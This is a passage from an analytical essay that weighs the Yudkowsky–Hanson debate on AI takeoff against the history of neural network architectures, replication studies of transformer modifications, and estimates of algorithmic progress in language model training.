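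In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could use. Cyc stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a link between a symbol for Bob and a symbol for engineer. A program called the inference engine combines such facts into chains of deduction. Lenat expected that with enough of this knowledge Cyc would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and doing its own experiments. In 1993 he and his colleague Ramanathan Guha called content the bottleneck in AI, and said that researchers could make only limited progress with "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation and representation.

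Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names inside it with random symbols and seeing what it can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check some simple axioms, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was fake, because its meaning came only from humans reading the English words. Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action too, and that anyone would lose the ability to converse if random symbols replaced every word they heard or spoke.

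Hanson's reply shows that the test is too harsh on anything that has to communicate. Cyc's inference engine would also make the same deductions under any consistent set of names. But Yudkowsky had identified a real weakness. Cyc had little to connect its symbols with anything else, because it had only the relations that its staff typed in. Language models also start with arbitrary symbols, since each fragment of a word reaches the network as a number. But a model learns how words are related from a vast number of examples of their use, so it would learn just as well if somebody shuffled all the numbers before training.

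At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that Cyc was supposed to take off once it had enough knowledge and "totally didn't". Hanson said that nobody had known how much knowledge was enough, and later conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Liu's *Cyc* puts the forty-year total at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, with no evidence of general intelligence. That works out at about seven dollars a rule and sixty rules per person per working day.

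Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, in which doctors could ask for patients suited to a clinical study and get the reasons for each choice. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also names the CIA and Goldman Sachs as customers, and quotes Guha's view that Cyc led to widely used techniques for organizing knowledge. These are solid results for a database business, but they fall short of Lenat's goal of building a machine that would learn for itself.

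Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and thought that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing and did not need Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore awards this point to Yudkowsky, which seems right.

Cyc failed, but Lenat may still have been right that a machine must know a great deal before it can learn quickly. His mistake may have been thinking that people could type it all in. Today's language models need an enormous amount of content, which they get from their training data. But they also needed an architecture that could absorb it, as Yudkowsky had insisted. Cyc had tens of millions of rules but no good way to learn from text, so adding more rules didn't help much.

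### Watson, Norvig and the habits of researchers

Yudkowsky thought the way researchers worked was further evidence for the importance of architecture. AI projects in 2011 tended to write their own code and use little of the content that others had built. He compared them to species, which can't exchange genes, and said they suffered far less from this than a country does when it cuts itself off from trade. Hanson replied that this described only the small community trying to build general AI, while the vast majority of AI researchers collected and applied small insights. He also blamed academic incentives, saying that a large store of content needs a large team, and that it's hard to publish a paper about a small local change to a big project.

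Academics' choice of research topics is weak evidence for either side, since they might neglect content because it matters little or because working on it doesn't earn them publications. Hanson expected commercial developers to behave differently. The inventors of the first cars didn't have to fit their designs to existing roads or filling stations, but a mature car industry needs parts and services that fit together. Hanson thought an industry of smart machines would settle on shared standards in the same way.

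He cited Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, as evidence from a working system. He considered it typical of recent successes in AI, which he attributed to a better ability to combine many small contributions. Watson does show that a team can make a lot of progress on a difficult task this way. But IBM built it to answer quiz questions, not to think in general. A specialized machine might need dozens of separate tricks because nobody had yet found a general method.

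Hanson's other example was a May 2011 essay by the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who was arguing with the linguist Noam Chomsky about how to study language. Hanson concluded that masses of data beat elegant theories, and that there is no simple theory of language, only a lot of messy detail. This is good evidence that a machine needs a lot of content to use language well. But it doesn't rule out a simple theory of how to learn language, which is closer to what Yudkowsky was looking for. A program could have a short, general learning method and still need billions of sentences.

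Norvig's argument and Watson's victory also support different parts of Hanson's view. If performance depends mostly on data, a system may need only a few well-chosen components, whereas Hanson attributed Watson's success to having many. He gave even more weight to hardware. He thought most AI successes came when computers got cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only a little of the credit.

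## How often have major architectural ideas appeared, and how new were they?

Hanson thinks that hardware mostly revives old methods. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he also cites the "usual lore" among older AI researchers that new architectural concepts almost always rearrange earlier ones. The history of the ideas behind today's language models is a fair test of both claims, because anyone can compare the original papers with earlier work.

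### Ideas that had to wait

Training uses backpropagation to work out how to change each parameter. The method goes backward from the output, layer by layer, and covers every parameter in a single pass. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis, but it caught on for neural networks only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their account in *Nature* in 1986.

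A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so it has far fewer parameters to learn. Kunihiko Fukushima described such a network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes. A mixture of experts contains many subnetworks and a router that sends each input to a few of them. The table lists the other main ideas, with approximate dates for when they came into wide use.

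| Idea | First statement | Later version that spread | Wide use | Years from first statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | Late 1980s | About 17 |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | 32 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | About 2024 | 33 |
| Linear attention | 1991 | 2020 | Partial, from 2025 | 34 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2000 | About 2015 | 18 |
| Attention | 2014 | Same | 2016 | 2 |
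| Residual connections | 2015 | Same | 2016 | 1 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Same | 2019 | 2 |

The table has roughly one idea every seven years, with three between 2014 and 2017. The five ideas from before 2000 each took more than fifteen years to catch on, while the three later ones took a year or two. We would expect this if the early ideas were impractical until computers got faster. Part of the contrast is an artifact, though, because an idea from 2016 that needs twenty years to catch on can't be in the table yet.

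Convolutional networks are Hanson's best case. Most of the design of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current boom, was more than twenty years old. LeCun's 1989 network had about 10,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that AlexNet's most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a far bigger network in about a week. AlexNet also had some newer parts, and it needed over a million labeled pictures that nobody had in 1989.

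One reader of that essay objects that ideas were scarcer than hardware. The reader argues that researchers in 2008 could have gone a long way with the transformer paper and the computers they had, whereas if they had been given modern chips instead, they might eventually have invented the transformer.

Rough arithmetic supports the reader on translation and Hanson on chatbots. The smaller translation model in the transformer paper took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. If a good graphics chip of 2008 managed 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second in practice, eight of them could have done that in 24 days, provided the model fitted in their small memories. GPT-3, the 2020 language model that led to ChatGPT, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken 50,000 of the same chips about a year. So the transformer could have been useful for translation nine years earlier, but nobody could have used it then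 to build anything like ChatGPT.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. It adds that a laboratory that found a new paradigm in 2030 could give it enormous computing power almost at once. If that's right, the next major idea may take much less time to lead to a system like ChatGPT.

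New hardware can also prompt new methods. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* cites video games, where each generation of machines could run the old algorithms faster but often did better with new ones. Programmers took far less than decades to work out what a new machine could do. In neural networks, too, several new ideas followed soon after graphics chips made large experiments affordable.

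### What was new in the transformer

Most of the transformer's parts were already in the literature when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it in June 2017. Researchers had been building translation programs since 2014 from an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. That year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which let the decoder look back at any word of the original. By 2016, other groups had applied attention within a single text. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, appeared in 2015. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range, followed in 2016.

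The transformer calculates a query, a key and a value for each position in the text, all of them lists of numbers. The weight that position i gives to position j is

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ is the query at i, kⱼ is the key at j, d is the length of each list, and the sum runs over all the positions m that i can draw on. The output at i is the average of the values with these weights. Dividing by √d was new. So was running several such calculations side by side, known as multi-head attention, and so were the particular wave-shaped signals that told the network where each word stood.

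Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *The novelty exposed* that the transformer paper varied the model's components to see what each contributed. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered translation quality by 0.9 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale. Replacing the wave-shaped position signals with learned ones made almost no difference, and later models dropped the wave-shaped signals.

The transformer's most important novelty was dropping the recurrent network. Earlier programs had added attention to a recurrent network such as the LSTM, which needs a thousand successive steps to read a thousand words, however many chips are available. Without the recurrent network, training no longer had to process words one at a time.

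Removing recurrence worked because other techniques and suitable hardware supported it. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network needed position signals. It also needed many layers, which residual connections and normalization made trainable, and chips good at large parallel calculations. This fits Hanson's argument that widely useful innovations need many small supporting ones.

The older researchers' lore describes the transformer quite well, but it is hard to refute, because almost any design counts as a rearrangement if one describes its parts loosely enough. The lore also leaves out how useful a rearrangement is. The transformer saved a great deal of compute, so a new combination of published parts can be a powerful insight in Yudkowsky's sense.

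### Several discoverers at once

In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published highway networks. In December, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks. Both teams wanted to train very deep networks, which ought to have been more capable but often did worse. He's team found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on. Their solutions were much alike:

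Highway layer: y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

Residual layer: y = F(x) + x

Here x is the layer's input, y is its output, and H or F is the layer's ordinary calculation. In a highway network, T is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the input to replace. Srivastava and his colleagues adapted it from the LSTM, which uses similar gates to preserve its memory. A residual network has no gate and always carries the whole input forward. In both designs, a layer can leave its input nearly unchanged when changing it wouldn't help, so extra layers do less harm. Kaiming He's team won that year's ImageNet competition with a 152-layer residual network, and their simpler version became the standard.

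This work came when it did because graphics chips had made it practical to train networks with dozens of layers, and the best ImageNet entries of 2014, with about twenty, had shown that depth helped. Anyone who tried to add more layers ran into the same obstacle, which few people had reason to worry about in 1995.

If two teams had each found the idea at a random time in a thirty-year period, there would have been about a 4 percent chance that they found it within seven months of each other. One such coincidence means little, since some are bound to happen by chance, but there are others. Within two months of Bahdanau's attention paper, two more groups published networks that retrieved items from a memory by how well they matched a query. A month before the transformer was published, a team at Facebook published a translation program that used convolutions instead of recurrence. Linformer,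 Performer and the Linear Transformer all appeared in 2020, and *Physics of Language Models* (2025) names all three as notable attempts to reduce the computation that attention requires.

Not every idea had several discoverers at once. The LSTM had no close rival in 1997, and backpropagation had several independent inventors, but they were spread over many years. The near-simultaneous cases suggest that once the hardware, data and earlier ideas are in place, the last step can be easy enough for several groups to take it within months. In such cases, losing the first team would have delayed the field very little. But this evidence is biased toward ideas that are easy to find. It cannot include deep ideas that nobody has thought of, which were Yudkowsky's main concern. The groups also read one another's papers, so secretive projects might make the same discovery at the same time less often.

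### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Large language models have changed much less in architecture than in scale since OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large transformer, in 2019. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, calculates that this is about 22,580 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 has. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) rates Kimi K3 as competitive with the best proprietary systems. Raschka (2025) compared leading open models, was struck by how similar they still were to GPT-2, and asked whether developers were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations".

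| Change since GPT-2 | What it does | Origin | Adoption in open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Simplifies normalization | 2019 | Standard |
| SwiGLU | Adds a gate to the calculation between attention layers | 2020 | Standard |
| Rotary positions | Mark word order by rotating queries and keys | 2021 | Standard |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several heads share keys and values | 2023 | Very common |
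| QK-norm | Normalizes queries and keys to steady training | 2023 | Common |
| Latent attention | Compresses stored keys and values | 2024 | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | 1991, 2017 | All the largest models |
| Sliding-window attention | Limits some layers to nearby words | 2019–2020 | Mixed; Mistral dropped it in one model |
| Linear attention in some layers | Keeps a fixed-size memory of the text | 1991, 2020 | Mixed; MiniMax dropped it |
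| Hyper-connections | Widen the residual connections | 2024 | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Looped layers | Run the same layers more than once | 2018 | GLM-5.4 |

Many of these changes reduce the memory or computation a model needs to run. As a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier words, which can exceed the chip's memory when the text is long. If every two attention heads share one set of keys and values, this storage halves. A mixture of experts reduces computation by using only some of the model's parameters for each word: 37 billion of 671 billion in DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as Raschka reports. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the largest open models of October 2026 all used a mixture of experts.

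Linear attention has had a less steady history. Ordinary attention applies the exponential function after multiplying a query by a key, so the program must compare every new query with every stored key. Linear attention transforms the query and the key separately before multiplying them. This lets the program add up the products of past keys and values in a single table of fixed size and use that table instead of the individual words, but the table can't keep everything. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists two models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, with three linear layers for every ordinary one, while MiniMax-M2 went back to ordinary attention.

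New models appear far more often than new ideas. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared ten main releases from three weeks. Türkoğlu examined the code of language models in a widely used public library and found that 39 of the 48 architectures added in 2025 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Meta's Llama, compared with 2 of 15 in 2023. Some of the increase is because the library's programmers began writing new models as edits of old ones in about 2024. But the differences between models can be very small. In this code, the attention block in Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional switch that is off by default. Türkoğlu notes that two lines can still matter a great deal in training.

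The newest designs make bigger changes, though these also have precedents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the transformer but changes its residual connections and compresses its attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides forty layers into an encoder and a decoder, a division that the first transformer had and GPT-2 dropped. GLM-5.4, dated 23 November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, a form of layer reuse that researchers had tried in 2018. Several other variants of attention each appear in only one model in the gallery. The gallery also includes xLSTM, a revised LSTM with no attention.

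All this evidence comes from open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their best systems, so they could be using something that isn't in the table. Apart from that possibility, the record since 2019 is close to what Hanson described: many modest changes, most of them published before the models that made them common, and a vast increase in scale.

### Extrapolating from a list of insights

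In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, tried to make a forecast from the history of insights. According to Epoch AI's review of such forecasts, the model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then guesses what fraction of the insights needed for human-level or transformative AI have already been found.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the guess. Suppose researchers found K insights in T years, and these make up a fraction f of the total. Then K/f − K insights remain. At the past rate of K/T per year, finding them takes

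T · (1 − f) / f years.

K has dropped out. A list twice as long would double both the number of insights still to find and the rate of finding them, so the length of the list makes no difference. With T = 73, the years from 1945 to 2018, only f is left to decide the date:

| Fraction already found | Years remaining | Date of the last insight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2026 |
| 50% | 73 | 2091 |
| 10% | 657 | 2675 |
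| 1% | 7,227 | 9245 |

Users who don't want to name a fraction can assume that the total number of insights follows a Pareto distribution. The total must be larger than the number found by 2018, since AI of this kind hadn't arrived by then. In the simplified version, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − (T / (T + t))^a, where a is the exponent. With a = 0.22, the chance is 3 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, close to the 4, 8 and 15 percent in Epoch AI's review. The median date falls after the year 3000. With a = 1, the same history gives 14, 30 and 53 percent, and a median of 2091. Users can't determine the right exponent from the list of past insights.

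Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of only 3 percent among the five formal models they compared, and gave half the weight to Ajeya Cotra's, which estimates how much compute such an AI would need. They also questioned the assumption that progress follows a straight line. It might slow down if researchers have already found the easiest insights, or speed up as more people and money go into the search.

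Hindsight also biases such lists, because the people who compile them know which ideas succeeded and leave out the ones that looked just as promising but led nowhere. A list from 2008 might well have put Bayesian networks, Yudkowsky's example of a deep insight, near the top, but today's leading language models aren't built from them. Recent ideas are also hard to judge. Somebody writing in 2005 could easily have omitted the LSTM, which was then eight years old and still ten years from wide use, and this would have made the line look too flat at the end. The table of eight ideas earlier in this section has the same hindsight bias, because each idea was chosen for its part in the systems that succeeded.

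## How often do proposed changes to an architecture work?

Estimating how often proposed changes work requires counting the failures as well as the successes. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested 19 published changes to the transformer, nearly all of which had been claimed to improve results. They trained 20 language models with about 1.2 billion parameters each, one for each change and one unmodified baseline. (The paper's abstract counts 20 modifications, but its table includes the baseline among them.) They trained every model on the same 23 billion word fragments in the same order, with the same settings and almost exactly the same compute. They then evaluated each model on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

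The baseline averaged 48.3 percent. After Zhao and colleagues allowed for luck, two changes beat it, five did worse and twelve were indistinguishable from it. They then tried 12 of the changes in models with 3 billion parameters, and one of the two that had beaten the baseline failed to train.

### Separating gains from luck

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same design end with slightly different scores. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times, with a different random seed each time, and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. They used the standard deviation, 0.21 points, as their noise floor. They counted a change as a possible success or failure if its score was more than two standard deviations above or below the baseline's average. There were six possible successes and six possible failures.

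Without repeated runs, researchers can easily mistake a lucky result for a better design. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a new design beat the ordinary one at 30 checkpoints during training. Further runs showed that the random seed used in that comparison had given the new design an unusually good result and the ordinary one an unusually bad one.

Testing many changes at once creates another problem. Researchers usually accept a result if luck alone would produce one that extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. If all 19 changes did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

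1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62.

At a 5 percent threshold, a change that makes no difference has a 2.5 percent chance of looking like an improvement by luck. If none of the 19 changes made a difference, the chance of at least one false success would be 38 percent (1 − 0.975¹⁹). The true figure is somewhat lower because the tests share a baseline and aren't independent. To account for this risk, Zhao and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. A result then counted only if it would occur by luck no more than about 0.26 percent of the time. Of the six possible successes, only Softpick and HybridNorm met that threshold.

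| Change | What it does | Points gained at 1.2 billion parameters | Verdict after correction | Points gained at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | Better | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Moves one of the two normalizations in each layer | +0.67 | Better | Failed to train |
| QK-norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | Unclear | +1.39 |
| QK-norm with GeGLU | Also changes the gate between attention layers | +0.34 | Unclear | +1.69 |
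| Hyper-connections (simplified) | Widen the residual connections | −2.03 | Worse | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each word without making the weights add up to 1 | −16.12 | Worse | −18.03 |

Softpick subtracts 1/n from every attention weight, where n is the number of words a position can draw on, and replaces negative results with zero. If ten words are available, any word with less than a tenth of the attention gets none. A model using Softpick trained normally at 3 billion parameters, but five other changes overtook Softpick at that size. Training with HybridNorm collapsed in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000.

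The count of two successes may be too high. Three runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. Under a t-test, which accounts for this, luck would produce a result as extreme as HybridNorm's about 11 percent of the time, even before any correction. Zhao and colleagues ran Softpick three times and got a probability of 0.0053 from a test of this kind, but correcting it by multiplying by 19 raises it to 0.10. The three worst failures pass even the stricter test, so the experiment is better evidence that some changes do harm than that any help.

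The results for larger models are more encouraging. All seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, and if it scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are.

### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had found similarly low success rates for changes to the LSTM. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, compared the standard version with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each design on each task, 5,400 runs in all, and no variant was significantly better than the standard version. But six of the eight variants only removed a part, so the study mainly tested which parts the LSTM needed. Two simpler versions did about as well as the original.

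Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, searched more widely. Their program started from the LSTM and a simpler relative called the GRU, and made random changes to the best hundred designs it had found. It tried 10,000 designs, and none consistently beat both. The LSTM improved most from a change of setting that made it keep more of its memory at the start of training, which other researchers had suggested in 2000. Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that if much better architectures existed, they were "not trivial to find".

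The transformer appeared two years later. Jozefowicz and colleagues had acknowledged that their program's best designs all resembled the GRU, so it had little chance of finding the transformer. Its 10,000 attempts were good evidence that the LSTM was hard to improve with small changes, but they couldn't rule out a much better design of a different kind.

Zhao and colleagues set out to update an experiment that Narang, Chung and colleagues reported in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes on a transformer with 223 million parameters and found that most didn't help. The changes that did help were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from inventors who had used the same software as Narang and colleagues. That last group suggests that a gain can depend on details of the code.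 To check their code for mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

The few successes included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts, all now standard in the largest open models. Zhao and colleagues' baseline already includes the first two. A low success rate in 2026 is therefore partly a result of earlier successes, since each new change has to improve on a design that already includes the best earlier ones. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper about a community challenge to improve language models within fixed limits, similarly reports that most changes look promising alone but not when added to an already competitive design.

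*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) examined how such comparisons depend on model size by training over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved fastest as compute increased, but it often wasn't the best at a particular size. At about 220 million parameters, for example, its loss was 1.75, while two modified transformers reached 1.70 and 1.71 with the same compute. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

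These rankings can be wrong about individual architectures. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, scaled much worse than the standard transformer in this study, but Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they had scaled up its largest version poorly. Anyone relying on the ranking would have rejected mixture of experts, which the largest open models now use.

### Was the test fair?

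Zhao and colleagues trained every change with the same settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Those settings suited the baseline, and a new design might need different ones. They argue that tuning each change separately would bring back the differences in tuning effort that make published claims hard to compare. Narang and colleagues had also used fixed settings, but they tried 25 new configurations of one change that had failed, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the better one reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard transformer's 2.182.

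Other evidence suggests that 25 attempts may not be enough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small transformers with hundreds of randomly chosen settings. The share of settings that came close to the best loss was 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. At those rates, a researcher would need about 37 random attempts at the smaller size and 10 at the larger for a 95 percent chance of finding a good setting. Because good settings are easier to find in larger models, the lack of tuning is less serious at 1.2 billion parameters.

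Some designs are still hard to tune. The original transformer normalized its numbers after each residual connection. Later ones do it before each layer's main calculation, a change the field took nearly three years to settle on. Lourie and colleagues compared the two placements and found the older one harder to tune at every stage. HybridNorm uses the older placement in half of each layer, so it might have succeeded at 3 billion parameters with a different learning rate. But a change that works only after a long search for settings is less useful.

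Gains can also shrink when the baseline is tuned better. *Physics of Language Models* cites research on optimizers, the rules that update a model's parameters. New optimizers were claimed to save 29 to 50 percent of training, but against a well-tuned baseline the best saved at most 9 percent at the largest size tested. If architectures are like optimizers in this respect, tuning every design equally might not raise the success rate much.

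The choice of changes could bias the results in either direction. Zhao and colleagues picked changes from several categories and required each to have a published test on a model with at least 500 million parameters. This excluded the many ideas that researchers try and abandon, and anything that companies keep secret. They also simplified some methods to fit their shared code. For instance, their version of hyper-connections lacks part of the original, so its failure doesn't show that DeepSeek was wrong to use hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4.

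A more serious problem is that a short test can miss a useful change. *Physics of Language Models* describes Canon layers, which mix the network's representation of each word with those of the three words before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion word fragments, the gain was smaller than the differences between runs with different random seeds. When models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on at least a trillion fragments of better text, every model with Canon layers beat every ordinary one of the same size and training length. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers cut the training needed to reach the ordinary model's best score on a test of knowledge by about 30 percent, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. Zhao and colleagues used less than a quarter as much training text as the test that missed this gain, so they would probably have missed it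 too. Some gains also grow with compute, which a single small test can't show.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues tested only changes that keep the model a transformer, so they left out the larger departures Yudkowsky would care about most. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that hybrid models, which keep only some of their attention layers, did better in mathematics, code and question answering than ordinary transformers given the same compute. Dropping attention altogether is riskier. In *Physics of Language Models*, models with only linear attention or similar memories matched transformers on standard tests, but couldn't reliably recall a birth year after 500 unrelated word fragments.

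### Rare ideas or equally good ones

Twelve of the 19 changes had no clear effect. This could mean that good ideas are rare, or that many designs are about equally good, so most changes replace one good design with another. Greff and colleagues' simplified LSTMs fit the second explanation.

Two changes to an architecture can look quite different but provide much the same benefit, so a team that has made one gains little from the other. For example, *Physics of Language Models* compares two kinds of linear attention, the more elaborate of which corrects what its memory already holds before adding to it. This kind scored up to 1.1 points higher than the simpler one, but the difference shrank to 0.3 points or less when both had Canon layers. The correction had apparently helped mostly by making nearby words easier to use, which Canon layers do more directly.

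If good ideas are rare, an AI project that finds one and keeps it secret may stay ahead in a race, but if many designs are equally good, its rivals can match its performance without discovering the secret. Neither explanation rules out a much better architecture far from the current one, as the LSTM searches showed.

The changes with no clear effect may also include many small improvements. The 3-billion-parameter baseline used about 2.5 times the compute of the smaller one and scored 1.6 points higher. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a change had to raise the score as much as using about 1.4 times the compute would to pass the corrected test. A change equivalent to 10 percent more compute would have raised the score by only 0.17 points, less than the noise floor. Twelve such changes would together triple efficiency if their gains multiplied (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), yet the experiment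 would probably have missed all of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a single such change, Zhao and colleagues would have needed nearly fifty runs with that change and as many of the baseline. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether Hanson's many small improvements exist.

Successes can be numerous and inexpensive even when the success rate is low. If researchers proposed 300 changes a year and one in twenty worked, the field would gain 15 improvements annually. Each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models took about 16 hours on eight chips, so a single test of all 19 changes took about 2,400 chip-hours. Confirming that a change helps a large model can cost far more. One of the runs that showed the benefit of Canon layers at 8 billion parameters took about 40,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $100,000.

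## How much of the gain in training efficiency came from new architectures?

Tests of single changes can't measure the combined effect of all the successful ones. Other researchers have instead estimated how much less compute it takes to train a language model to a given standard than it did a decade ago, then tried to work out which ideas account for the reduction. The result would favor Yudkowsky's view if one or two ideas account for most of the reduction, and Hanson's if it came from hundreds of small ones.

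### Estimating the total

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on the same few collections of text. They couldn't retrain the old models with more compute, so they fitted a scaling law with extra terms for the passage of time:

L = E + A / (N · e^(g·t))^α + B / (D · e^(h·t))^β

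Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the publication date in years. The constants g and h are rates of progress. If g is 0.7, a year of new methods helps as much as doubling the number of parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so compute savings grow at the combined rate g + h.

In the model Ho and colleagues preferred, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but this is an extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Over nine years, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of about 190-fold and 17-million-fold. Compute budgets grew about a million-fold in the same period, so on the central estimate, better methods contributed less than additional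 compute.

They also estimated that the transformer contributed a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20 percent of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, so most of the gain would have come from other ideas. But they assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, and later experiments contradict this.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The formula treats all laboratories in a given year as equally skilled, but some have better methods than others and choose their training budgets accordingly. Suppose laboratories with good methods can get competitive results with modest amounts of data, while weaker ones need more data to compensate. Extra data would then appear almost useless in the published results. Since models still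 improved over the years, the fit would link that improvement to the date and overstate progress. If the best laboratories also used the most data, the fit would understate progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year came out as 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

There is some evidence for the first case. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary only the amount of data, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so it could be about nine times too high. Because the growth is exponential, correcting the rate would shrink the total gain from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies differ in other ways too. A threefold gain in nine years is also hard to believe, because Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer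 of 2017 matched a translation program of 2014 with 61 times less compute.

Ho has since called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". In February 2026 he published a new best guess with Epoch AI: a tenfold gain every year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He added that his guess might vary from day to day. Like the earlier estimate, the new one counts gains from better data as well as better methods, but it also covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason.

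Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, tracks the models that reach an existing level of ability with the least training compute so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running a model rather than training one. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that this mostly reflects distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. He estimates that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold in total since 2018.

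| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The core learning method since 2018, after the transformer | About 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training on text, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level of ability | About 60 |

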